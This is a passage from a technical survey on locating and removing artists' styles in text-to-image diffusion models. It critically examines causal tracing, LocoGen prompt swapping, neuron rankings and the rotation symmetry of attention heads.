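A removal test often needs only a yes-or-no answer. Su and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect whether the prompt named any artist. Classifiers using CSD vectors were 92.5% accurate for simple prompts and 70.2% for complex ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect of an artist's name in a complex prompt is therefore often hard to detect, even without an ablation.

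### UnlearnCanvas and its style classifier

In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to measure whether a model has lost a style. They had found that a classifier trained on WikiArt labelled 85.4% of WikiArt test pictures correctly but only 56.7% of pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0.

The dataset contains 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and horses, along with versions of every photograph in 60 styles, made with the online photo editor Fotor. *GUDA* (2026), which reuses the dataset, reports a total of about 24,400 pictures, including the originals. Every photograph appears in every style, so the style can't be guessed from the subject. The drawback is that "Van Gogh" here means the output of Fotor's Van Gogh filter, and some styles, such as Mosaic and Neon Lines, don't belong to any artist.

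Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained image classifiers for styles and objects. The style classifier labelled 98% of the fine-tuned model's pictures correctly. After removing a style from the model, they calculate three percentages:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures for the removed style that the classifier no longer assigns to it.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures in other styles that still receive the right style label.
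- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures that still receive the right object label.

A high unlearning accuracy can result from damage to the pictures. Two methods for removing styles, ESD and UCE, had almost the same unlearning accuracy, at 98.58% and 98.40%. But the classifier recognised the object in 93.96% of pictures after ESD and in only 47.71% after UCE. The Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) averaged 65.55 for ESD and 182.01 for UCE across experiments that removed styles and objects.

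A classifier also has to assign a label to a picture that shows nothing recognisable. When Zhang and colleagues used ESD to remove objects instead of styles, many of the resulting pictures had no clear object and looked like waves or foliage. The classifier mostly labelled them "Sea" or "Trees". Similarly, if a style classifier's label changes from Van Gogh to another style after an ablation, the new picture does not necessarily have that other style.

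The style classifier also failed on newer generators. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, wanted to use it in an ablation study, but it correctly classified only 9.9% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 9.5% from Nitro-1-PixArt, both diffusion transformers that need very few denoising steps. The average unlearning accuracy would therefore have been about 90% even with no ablation.

Xu and colleagues retrained a separate classifier for each generator, using 50 of the styles and a class for plain pictures. Each classifier did much better on the generator it was trained for.

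| Pictures from | Released classifier | Classifier for the other generator | Classifier for this generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 9.9% | 51.1% | 77.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 9.5% | 52.6% | 66.7% |

The improvement shows that the pictures contained differences between styles that the released classifier had missed. Xu and colleagues still kept only the ten styles, including Van Gogh, that the retrained classifiers recognised at least 80% of the time in two sets of pictures from each generator. Because these classifiers learned from each generator's pictures, they measure whether a picture looks like that generator's usual "Van Gogh", not whether it resembles Van Gogh's actual paintings.

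### Human raters

People can notice damage that a style score would miss, but most are not experts on painters. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 untrained people a picture and four possible matches, one of them by the same artist, and collected three answers for each question. The participants did worse than most of the automatic methods, including CSD.

That test asked people to match different works by the same artist, which is harder than judging an ablation, where raters can compare two pictures made from the same prompt and seed alongside several of the artist's real paintings. The raters shouldn't know which picture came from the altered model. They should also judge style and picture quality separately, because asking which picture looks more like a Van Gogh would mix the two. Art historians may be better at identifying the style, but they too may count an artist's subjects as part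 of it, as the historians in the study by Limpijankit and colleagues often did.

### A falling CLIP score with the style intact

Suppose a researcher generates "a house in the style of Van Gogh" with 50 seeds, then repeats this with unit A turned off and again with unit B turned off. The averages in the table are invented.

| Measurement | Both units on | Unit A off | Unit B off |
|---|---|---|---|
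| CLIP score for "style of Van Gogh" | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CSD similarity to Van Gogh's paintings | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Pictures in which a classifier recognises a house | 97% | 96% | 30% |

The CLIP score falls by the same amount whether unit A or unit B is off, so the score alone can't show which unit controls the style. With unit A off, the pictures show ordinary houses without Van Gogh's brushwork. With unit B off, the walls and roof become shapeless swirls, but the colours and brushstrokes remain. CLIP compares the text with the whole picture, so losing the house can lower the score even though the style is intact.

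The mistake shows in the CSD similarity, which falls below 0.5 without unit A but stays above 0.8 without unit B. The CLIP score fell without unit B because most of the pictures no longer show a recognisable house. The object classifier finds one in only 30% of them.

Real results may be less clear, because severe damage to a picture can also lower its CSD similarity. If unit B's score had fallen to 0.60, the researcher could switch the unit off for the prompt "a photograph of a house", which has no Van Gogh style to lose. If those houses also dissolve, the unit affects more than style, so the lower score is not good evidence that it controls Van Gogh's style.

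## Finding the layers where an artist's name takes effect

The 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 24,960 key and value neurons in total. Ranking them all at once would produce many large differences by chance, so researchers usually start by finding the layers where an artist's name affects the picture. The two main methods are causal tracing and prompt swapping. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the artist's name, then restore one layer to see whether the style returns. In prompt swapping, they keep the name in the prompt but withhold it from a few layers to see whether the style disappears.

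### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on where language models store facts. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has the same architecture as version 1.5. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure is:

1. Generate a picture normally and save each layer's activations (the clean run).
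2. Add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", the vectors that enter the text encoder, and generate again (the corrupted run). The style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the output of one layer with its values from the clean run. If the layer is in the U-Net, do this at every denoising step.
4. Compute the CLIP score between the new picture and the original prompt.
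5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer.

A layer counts as causal if restoring it alone brings the style back. The size of the effect is

AIE = |CLIP(x_restored, c) − CLIP(x_corrupted, c)|

where c is the original prompt and AIE stands for average indirect effect. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer is restored, so in practice the researchers compared the scores of the restored pictures. To set a cut-off, they had people judge which restored pictures matched the prompt, using ten prompts for each attribute. The full set of style prompts combined 80 everyday objects with six artists and the Baroque style, which gives 560 prompts.

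The text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The only causal part of the encoder was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). This location was also causal for objects, colours and actions, so it is not specific to style. It may matter because it comes early. The vector for "Gogh" first takes in information from "Van" in this layer, and later positions in the prompt can then draw on the restored vector. Restoring a later layer's output may be too late, because the noise has already spread to those positions.

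Basu and colleagues checked the result by editing the model. They changed one weight matrix in the first self-attention layer so that an artist's name had the effect of a more generic phrase, and the style disappeared. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not have the intended effect. The edit for "Van Gogh" did not reliably work for the prompt "Starry night painting", which shares no tokens with his name. The layer therefore seems to process the artist's name, while the ability to produce his style seems to be elsewhere in the model.

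In the U-Net, causal layers were spread widely, with more in the upsampling path than in the downsampling path. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within a single denoising step it has received nothing from the prompt. Restoring it can bring back the style only because its saved activations come from a run in which the latent was already turning into a Van Gogh. The layer may simply be passing on a partly formed image. This explanation fits another experiment, in which the researchers replaced the whole encoded prompt with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored one. Restoring certain layers still produced the right object.

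In 2024, Basu and colleagues applied causal tracing to more models and found that the results did not carry over to the newer ones.

| Model | Text encoder | Causal place in the text encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder | First self-attention layer | Many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One larger CLIP encoder | First self-attention layer | Many |
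| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | No single place | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No single place | No strong ones |

They concluded that a model has a single causal location only when its only text encoder is a single CLIP encoder. In SDXL, restoring a layer in one encoder may fail because the other encoder still passes on the corrupted name.

### LocoGen's search by prompt swapping

The same 2024 paper by Basu and colleagues introduced prompt swapping under the name LocoGen. Normally, every cross-attention layer in the U-Net receives the same encoded prompt. LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers a prompt without the artist's name, while the rest still receive the original. If the style disappears, those layers control it.

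The search takes N prompts T_1 to T_N that name an artist, each with a counterpart that does not. With M cross-attention layers and a window of m adjacent layers, it works as follows:

1. Place the window at layer j, so that it covers layers j to j + m − 1.
2. For each pair of prompts, generate a picture with the counterpart in the window and the original everywhere else.
3. Compute a_j, the average CLIP score between these pictures and their original prompts.
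4. Repeat for every position of the window and choose the one with the lowest a_j.

Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search small. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 54,740 ways to choose three of them but only 68 ways to choose three in a row. However, the search can miss a style controlled by two layers far apart. The researchers set m to the size of the smallest window that lowered the score enough. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score levelled off after two layers.

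The table gives the layer where the best window starts. A "fact" here means something like who the president of the United States is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | n/a | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |

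For style, the window covers two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three in SDXL. The two in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are layers 8 and 9, which are the first two cross-attention layers in the U-Net's upsampling path if the numbering starts at 1. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures, has the same locations as version 1.5, so Basu and colleagues suggest that location depends more on the architecture than on the training data. But fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it may just have left the locations unchanged.

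The windows for style overlap with those for other kinds of content. The style window starts at the same layer as the window for objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and at the same layer as the window for facts in SDXL. In DeepFloyd, the locations for Van Gogh and Monet differ, so a researcher would need to search separately for each artist.

A weakness of LocoGen is that its CLIP score for the full prompt also falls if the swap damages the house. The choice of counterpart prompt affects this too. In the paper's description of the method, the counterpart keeps the object and changes only the style, but the appendix gives the counterpart for style as just "a painting". In that version, the prompt given to the layers in the window omits the house as well as Van Gogh.

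A human check addressed part of this problem. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, each with one from the normal model and one with the swap, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The pairs came from every model in the table except DeepFloyd. The reported agreement of 92.58% is the share of ratings above 1, so it counts even slight changes. Results were weaker for style than for facts or objects.

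| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 63.61% | 37.50% | 13.89% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 81.11% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Facts | 100% | 95.83% | 86.67% | 59.17% |

The swap therefore usually weakened a style without removing it. The raters knew which picture came from the altered model and were asked whether the style had decreased, which may have encouraged higher ratings.

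### LocoEdit

Prompt swapping has to run every time the model generates a picture. To make the change permanent, Basu and colleagues rewrote the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen had found, using a method called LocoEdit. Let Ŵ be the original key matrix and W the new one. The rows of X_orig are the vectors for the last subject token in prompts that name the artist, and the rows of X_target are the corresponding vectors from prompts that don't. LocoEdit chooses the W that minimises

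‖X_orig W − X_target Ŵ‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²

The first term makes the new key for "Gogh" match the old key for a generic painting, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. The solution is a single formula, so it needs no training:

W = (X_origᵀ X_orig + λI)⁻¹ (X_origᵀ X_target Ŵ + λŴ)

The value matrix changes in the same way, and λ is 0.01 for both. LocoEdit lowered the CLIP score for style most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. On 320 prompts without an artist, an edit for style hardly changed the average CLIP score (here multiplied by 100), which went from 30.04 to 29.99.

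### Why restoring and replacing give different answers

Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore the style when the artist's name is corrupted in all the others. Prompt swapping tests whether the style survives when the name is withheld from only a few layers. Suppose that only two layers, A and B, affect the style.

| How the style arises | Restore A alone | Withhold the name from A alone |
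|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | Style returns | Style stays |
| Both layers are necessary | Style stays away | Style disappears |
| Only A matters | Style returns | Style disappears |

If either layer is enough, causal tracing finds both and prompt swapping finds neither. If both are necessary, it is the other way round.

This may explain why cross-attention layers were mostly not causal in the 2023 study, although two of them controlled style in the 2024 study. Restoring one layer may not be enough to bring back the style, while withholding the name from two layers may remove something necessary for it. Other differences between the methods could also contribute. Causal tracing replaces the name with noise, which is outside the model's normal range of inputs, while prompt swapping replaces it with an ordinary phrase. Causal tracing also copies a layer's output, which may contain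 information about the picture so far, while prompt swapping changes only the text that the layer receives.

Basu and colleagues describe this as the difference between indirect and direct effects. Prompt swapping has an advantage in a search for neurons because it can't bring in a partly generated image from another run.

### Diffusion transformers

Testing every window takes longer in models with more layers. Zarei and colleagues (2025) therefore ranked the blocks of diffusion transformers by a quicker measure and used prompt swapping only to check the result. Their measure is the length of the vector that a text token adds to an image token through attention. Unlike the heatmaps of Ferrara and colleagues, it depends on the value vector as well as the attention weight. For each artist, they scored each block by averaging the measure over image positions, prompts and seeds, then withheld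 the name from the K highest-scoring blocks.

In PixArt-α, the researchers swapped prompts by changing the input to cross-attention, as in LocoGen. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so they ran the model with and without the artist's name, then copied the text vectors from the run without the name into the chosen blocks of the run with it.

The researchers tested 1,108 artists from WikiArt, using 20 prompts per artist to find the blocks and 30 others for evaluation. They measured style with CSD, which they considered more reliable for this than the CLIP score. Most of their detailed results for artists concern PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks. Withholding the name from four blocks was enough for about 80% of the artists, but some styles needed many more. Picasso typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12, while James Turrell and Patrick Caulfield needed very few. Van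 Gogh, the usual example in this research, is therefore harder to localise in this model than most artists.

To look for a pattern, Zarei and colleagues grouped the artists by the number of blocks each style needed and gave the groups to the language model GPT-4o. It described the styles that needed few blocks as simpler and more abstract, and those that needed many as more detailed and textured. This is plausible for Caulfield and Van Gogh, but a language model can often generate an explanation even for an arbitrary grouping, so ratings made without knowledge of the groups would be better evidence.

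The measure also does not always find the best blocks. In a comparison on PixArt-α, the researchers tried all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first.

| Blocks without the name | CLIP score | CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2255 | 0.8481 |
| Six chosen by the attention measure | 0.2061 | 0.7781 |
| Best window of six adjacent blocks | 0.2023 | 0.7669 |

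The attention measure achieved about 85% of the best window's drop and was about 28 times faster. A high score shows only that the name adds a lot to the image vectors in that block. This addition may not be what makes the picture look like a Van Gogh.

In SANA, artists' names and other concepts had most of their effect in a few blocks, while in PixArt-α the effect was more spread out. Knowing which layers matter in one model is therefore little help in finding them in another.

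Localisation can still make removing a style more efficient. Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned PixArt-α to remove the styles of the 30 artists it imitated best, one at a time. Changing five blocks worked about as well as changing all 28, and it was 15–20% faster, used about 30% less memory and did less damage to other styles.

### Attention heads and denoising steps

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, or 128 heads in total. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each head is connected with 34 broad concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns. They chose ten words for each concept and generated 2,100 pictures, each in 50 denoising steps. At each step, they took one random word per concept and measured how strongly each head's queries matched the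 words' keys. The best-matching concept received one point for that head. A concept's total, out of 105,000 points per head, shows how relevant the head is to it.

To test the totals, Park and colleagues weakened heads one by one, starting with either the most or the least relevant. For a picture of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had weakened 71. They found similar patterns for other concepts and in SDXL. They also used the totals to edit several attributes of pictures, including their style.

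This is evidence that heads specialise, but not that any head specialises in Van Gogh, because the concepts were far broader than single artists. The test weakened a head by multiplying its attention weights for the prompt's words by −2, which reverses and doubles the head's contribution, whereas an ablation would only remove it. A concept might therefore disappear because the reversed contribution suppresses it, even if switching the head off would have left the concept in the picture.

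The timing of an intervention also matters. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) changed features learned by a sparse autoencoder at different stages of generation. Early changes could control the composition, middle changes could still alter the style but not the composition, and late changes could alter only small details of texture. LocoGen withholds the artist's name at every step, so it can't show when the name has its effect. Swapping the prompt only in the middle steps might weaken the style while disturbing the layout less, but this would need testing on individual artists.

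### Autoregressive image generators

Next-scale autoregressive models, a newer type, generate pictures by predicting grids of image tokens instead of removing noise. They predict a very coarse grid first, then a series of finer ones, each based on the prompt and the coarser grids. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended localisation to models that they place in this family, including Infinity and HunyuanImage-3.0.

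LoCo, a method from Jiang and colleagues, scores each combination of layer, scale and position in the grid by how much information the attention heads there take from the concept's tokens. It then replaces the prompt with a neutral one at the top-scoring 5% of combinations. The test prompts cover 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including artists and styles. Jiang and colleagues report that concepts take effect in more than one layer, first at coarse scales and only at some positions.

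The main numerical tests concern nudity and violence, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works for artists. In Infinity, swapping the prompt reduced detections of nudity from 211 to 55 and of violence from 1,282 to 251. The swap for nudity also made images from ordinary prompts worse, raising their Fréchet Inception Distance from 29.32 to 52.42. Fine-tuning the model at the chosen combinations instead raised the distance only to 29.90, but left 75 detections of nudity.

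Jiang and colleagues also found that 94.7% of the signal they targeted was in the first two of ten scales. Their example is nudity, which depends on the layout of a figure. Van Gogh's palette might also enter at a coarse scale, but his brushstrokes could enter later. Position in the picture may also be less useful for a style, which usually covers the whole picture.

### Why a layer that controls style may have no style neuron

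Swapping the prompt in layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 can change all 5,120 of their key and value neurons at every token position from the first changed word onward. If the style disappears, some of that activity mattered, but the swap can't distinguish between one neuron carrying the style and all of them contributing.

For example, suppose Van Gogh's style corresponds to a direction spread evenly over the 1,280 value neurons of one layer. Switching off one neuron then removes about 0.08% of the style's strength, and switching off 100 removes about 8%. If the direction instead lies along a single neuron, switching that neuron off removes all of it. Withholding the artist's name from the whole layer would have the same effect in both cases, so Basu and colleagues had to rank and switch off individual neurons in a separate experiment.

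A layer that controls style may also just pass information on. The text encoder turns "Van Gogh" into a vector before the U-Net receives it, and later layers may turn that information into thick brushstrokes. The cross-attention layer between them would control the style even if the neurons that produce the brushstrokes were elsewhere, such as in the feed-forward layers. The same two layers also control Monet's style, so any neuron in them that responds selectively to Van Gogh would have to account for only a small part of what the layers do.

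Prompt swapping can give clearer evidence when it fails to remove a style. If Van Gogh's style survives in PixArt-α after the researchers withhold his name from four blocks, then the style does not depend on any neuron's response to the name in those blocks' cross-attention layers, because the swap removed all of those responses. A neuron in those layers might still contribute to the style without being necessary for it.

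## Ranking cross-attention neurons by their response to an artist's name

Basu and colleagues found that cross-attention layers 8 and 9 control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then looked for individual style neurons in those layers. They ranked the key and value neurons by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 during generation. The style faded, and they concluded that knowledge of a style can be stored in a small subset of neurons. But the style could also fade this way if every neuron in the layer contributed a little to it.

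### LocoGen's neuron experiment

For each key or value matrix W in the chosen layers, the procedure is:

1. Collect prompts that name the artist, such as "A painting of a river in the style of Monet", and prompts without any particular style.
2. Encode each prompt and keep only the vector c of its last subject token, which is "Monet" in this example.
3. Compute z = cW, which gives the activations of 1,280 neurons.
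4. For each neuron, compute a z-score for the difference between the two groups of prompts.
5. Rank the neurons by the absolute value of the z-score.
6. Generate pictures with the highest-ranked neurons switched off.

The first five steps use only the text, so the search takes very little compute, but the ranking contains no information about style as it appears in a picture. A neuron could rank first without having any visible effect, and only the last step tests whether it has one.

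Basu and colleagues report modifying 50 or 100 neurons "out of 1280". The two layers have four key and value matrices between them, so switching off 100 neurons in each matrix would affect 400 of 5,120, which is still only about 8%.

To measure the effect, they computed the CLIP score between the pictures and the text "style of" followed by the artist's name. They tested Dalí, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Greg Rutkowski, and report that the score dropped when the neurons were off. The paper plots the scores as bars but doesn't give the exact drops. Example pictures for Van Gogh (a rocky shore), Picasso (a grieving woman) and Monet (a river) show the results with 50 and then 100 neurons off.

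Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse. Basu and colleagues suggest that the neurons also hold information about other visual attributes. The drop in quality weakens the evidence from the CLIP score, because damage to a picture can lower the score too.

The chart compares five conditions: the normal model, 30, 50 or 100 neurons switched off, and whole layers given a different prompt. No condition switches off random neurons, so the chart can't show how much of the drop would come from switching off any 100 neurons. No condition switches off Monet's neurons for a Van Gogh prompt either. If that also removed Van Gogh's style, the neurons would respond to artists in general, or to something else that the two sets of prompts share.

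### What a high z-score means

The usual z-score for the difference between two groups is

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the neuron's mean activations with and without the artist's name, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of prompts. The table gives three invented neurons, with 20 prompts in each group and the same standard deviation in both.

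| Neuron | Mean with the name | Mean without it | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −6.3 |

For neuron A, the difference is 0.6 and the denominator is √(0.09/20 + 0.09/20) ≈ 0.095, so z is about 6.3. Neuron B's difference is 20 times smaller, but it ranks higher because its activation hardly varies between prompts. A z-score measures how reliably a neuron responds rather than how strongly. It also grows with the number of prompts, so with 57 in each group instead of 20, neuron A would score 10.7 without responding any more strongly.

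Neuron C ties with A because the ranking ignores the sign of the change, but setting both to zero undoes the artist's name's effect on A and exaggerates it on C. The name lowers C from 0.80 to 0.20, and setting C to zero lowers it further. Setting A to zero removes the 0.60 that the name added, but also the 0.20 that was there without the name. Subtracting the name's average effect instead (0.60 from A and −0.60 from C) would leave the rest of each activation intact.

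Testing 1,280 neurons also produces some high scores by chance. At the 5% level, about 64 neurons would pass even if none of them differed between the two groups. Keeping the chance of any false hit below 5% requires raising the threshold for |z| from about 2 to about 4.1. Neuron A would still pass easily. But a ranking applies no threshold, so its top 100 would be filled even if fewer than 100 neurons differed between the groups.

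A stricter threshold wouldn't solve a bigger problem, which is that almost every neuron should differ between the groups. The prompts without an artist have no token "Monet", so the vectors from those prompts must belong to some other word, such as "river". Let d be the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. The difference in the mean activation of neuron k is then

m₁ − m₂ = d · w_k

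where w_k is the neuron's column of W. This is zero only if w_k happens to be exactly at right angles to d. Comparing "river" with "teapot" would also shift nearly all 1,280 neurons, and nobody would call the top 100 teapot neurons on that evidence.

The scores may be high as well as numerous, because all of Monet's vectors come from the same token and differ only because of the words before it, which tends to keep the standard deviation small. Part of d may also have nothing to do with Monet, since the artist's name usually comes later in the prompt than the subject and CLIP's encoder includes each token's position in its vector. A neuron can therefore rank highly because it responds to surnames or to late positions in a prompt. Using another artist's name in the same place for comparison would remove both differences.

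### Why the top 100 neurons can weaken a style that all 1,280 share

If all 1,280 neurons contributed equally to a direction, switching off 100 of them would remove only about 8% of its strength, but their shares are unlikely to be equal. If the values of d · w_k across neurons followed a bell curve centred on zero, some neurons would have much larger shares than others, and those neurons would rank highest.

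The table shows how much of the direction's strength would disappear in that case. Its values hold if every neuron has the same standard deviation, which makes ranking by z-score the same as ranking by the size of the difference.

| Neurons off | Random choice | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 16% |
| 50 | 4% | 23% |
| 100 | 8% | 38% |

No neuron in this calculation specialises in Monet, yet switching off the top 8% removes more than a third of the difference his name makes in the layer. The style would fade, and fade further as the number of neurons switched off rises from 30 to 50 to 100, which is the pattern Basu and colleagues describe. If a handful of dedicated neurons carried the style, switching off 30 should already produce most of the effect.

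Doing better than random neurons isn't enough to show that a style is localised. By the same calculation, the top 100 would do better than a random 100, 38% against 8%, even in this layer without any style neurons. A comparison with random neurons would still help to rule out general damage as the cause of the drop.

### Rotating a head without changing the picture

There is also a more basic reason to doubt that single key and value neurons mean much. Each of the eight heads in these layers has 160 key neurons and 160 value neurons, and the axes along which the model measures them are arbitrary. Take any orthogonal matrix R of size 160 × 160, that is, a rotation or reflection, for which RRᵀ = I. Multiplying a head's queries and keys by R leaves every attention score as it was:

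(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

The values can change in the same way if the head's output matrix W_O compensates. With A for the attention weights,

A(VR)(RᵀW_O) = AVW_O

Building R into the weight matrices changes the model's neurons but not the picture it generates for any given prompt and seed, apart from rounding errors. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) calls this the rotation symmetry of self-attention and attributes it to the lack of an element-wise activation function (a nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately). The algebra is the same for cross-attention.

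The two-neuron example from the beginning shows how this affects a search. Van Gogh's direction was (0.6, 0.8) and Monet's was (0.8, −0.6), so both neurons contributed to both styles. Let the columns of R be these two directions.

| Prompt | Neurons 1 and 2, original | Neurons 1 and 2, after R |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 3, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Monet | 4, −3 | 0, 5 |

The new model generates the same pictures as the old one, but it has a perfect Van Gogh neuron and a perfect Monet neuron, and the old one has neither. A rotation can also turn a perfect style neuron into a pattern spread over all 160 neurons of its head. Whether a neuron-level search succeeds can therefore depend on a choice of axes that has no effect on the model's images.

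There are many such choices. A head with 160 dimensions has 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 independent rotations for its queries and keys, and as many again for its values, by the formula in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). R doesn't even have to be a rotation. Any invertible matrix will do, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), as long as its inverse (or, for queries and keys, its inverse transpose) goes into the matching weights. Such a matrix can stretch as well as rotate, so even the relative sizes of two neurons' activations are partly arbitrary.

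This argument removes any reason to expect style neurons in these layers in advance, but it doesn't prove that they don't exist. The architecture doesn't favour any set of axes, but training may, because common optimisers such as Adam scale the update of each weight separately. A trained model's axes could also line up with artists by chance.

A researcher could test this directly by applying a random rotation to every head, repeating the ranking and switching off the same number of neurons. If the style faded just as much as before, the original neurons would have no special role, but if it faded much less, the model's own axes would matter. The test needs no training because the rotation R cancels out.

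Measures that don't depend on the axes avoid the problem. According to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), only the product W_V W_O is identifiable from a layer's output, not the individual value directions. Zarei and colleagues rank blocks by the length of the vector that a text token adds to an image token. This length depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, so it stays the same under any R. Whole heads also remain meaningful units, because R doesn't mix one head with another.

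*GaugeQuant* (2026) describes two other parts of a transformer that do restrict the choice of axes. The first is rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. It allows only rotations within each pair, but doesn't restrict the values any further. The second is the feed-forward layers, where the neighbouring weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before it is not the same as rotating after it. Single neurons are therefore more plausible as natural units in feed-forward layers than in cross-attention layers.

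### Concept neurons in Cones

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) had already reported "concept neurons" in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Unlike the neurons in LocoGen, each of these is a single weight in a key or value matrix. Switching these neurons off makes a concept appear instead of disappear.

Their aim was to make the model generate one particular subject, such as somebody's cat, from a few photographs. Other methods do this by fine-tuning the model's weights. Liu and colleagues instead look for weights that they can set to zero. They give the cat a rare token as its name and define a loss

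L = L_sub + λL_pr

where L_sub measures how badly the model reconstructs the photographs when the prompt contains the new name, and L_pr measures how badly it does on pictures of other cats. Shrinking a weight θ to αθ, with α slightly below 1, changes the loss by approximately

L(αθ) − L(θ) ≈ −(1 − α) θ ∂L/∂θ

Shrinking θ therefore lowers the loss if θ ∂L/∂θ is positive. For example, if θ is 0.5 and ∂L/∂θ is 0.2, shrinking θ to 0.4 lowers the loss by about 0.02. If θ were −0.5 and the gradient were the same, shrinking it to −0.4 would raise the loss by about 0.02.

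A positive product at one point is a weak criterion. If the signs of weights and gradients were unrelated, half of all weights would meet it. Setting a weight to zero is also a much bigger change than shrinking it slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the product over a series of steps as the weights gradually change, and keep the weights whose total exceeds a threshold. In practice, they give each weight its own scaling factor, train these factors for 1,000 steps, and set to zero the weights whose factors have fallen far enough.

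For a single subject, this selects 1.32% of the weights on average. Setting them to zero makes the model generate the cat in new scenes when a prompt contains its name. The generated pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.725 to the photographs, close to the 0.731 of DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the whole model. They matched the prompt slightly better than DreamBooth's, at 0.361 compared with 0.344. Setting the weights for both a cat and a wooden pot to zero produced pictures containing both.

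The experiment shows that one can teach the model a new subject by deleting weights, using 1,000 training steps to choose which ones to delete. It would be wrong to conclude that the model had stored the cat in those weights. They were active all along without producing it, and the photographs came from online shops and a stock-photo site, with no reason to think that the model had already learned this cat. The result shows that the network is surprisingly flexible, but it doesn't support the idea that switching off a few neurons would remove a style the model has already learned.

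Liu and colleagues also argue that concept neurons for different subjects are well separated. In one layer, the cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their concept neurons. But small sets rarely overlap much by chance. Two random selections of 1.32% of the weights would share about 0.7% of their combined total, so the observed overlap may be higher than chance, depending on how many weights the method selected in that layer. The layer's name also contains "attn1", which in Hugging Face's naming scheme identifies a self-attention layer, so it processes the picture and takes no direct input from the prompt.

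*Cones* compares its method with other ways of teaching a model a subject, but not with deleting an equal number of random weights. It covers style only in an appendix, with example pictures and no measurements. The choice of axes matters here too, because rotating a head changes every entry of its key and value matrices. The same method would therefore probably select different weights in an equivalent model.

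### Later work on styles in cross-attention

More recent studies of style have often worked with layers instead of neurons. *StyleProtect* (2025), which aims to protect artists against fine-tuning on their work, measured how strongly the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 attend to artists' names and to words for content. The middle layers were the most sensitive to the names. This roughly agrees with LocoGen, which identified layers 8 and 9 by changing the prompt. The agreement is useful because a layer can attend strongly to a name without changing the style much.

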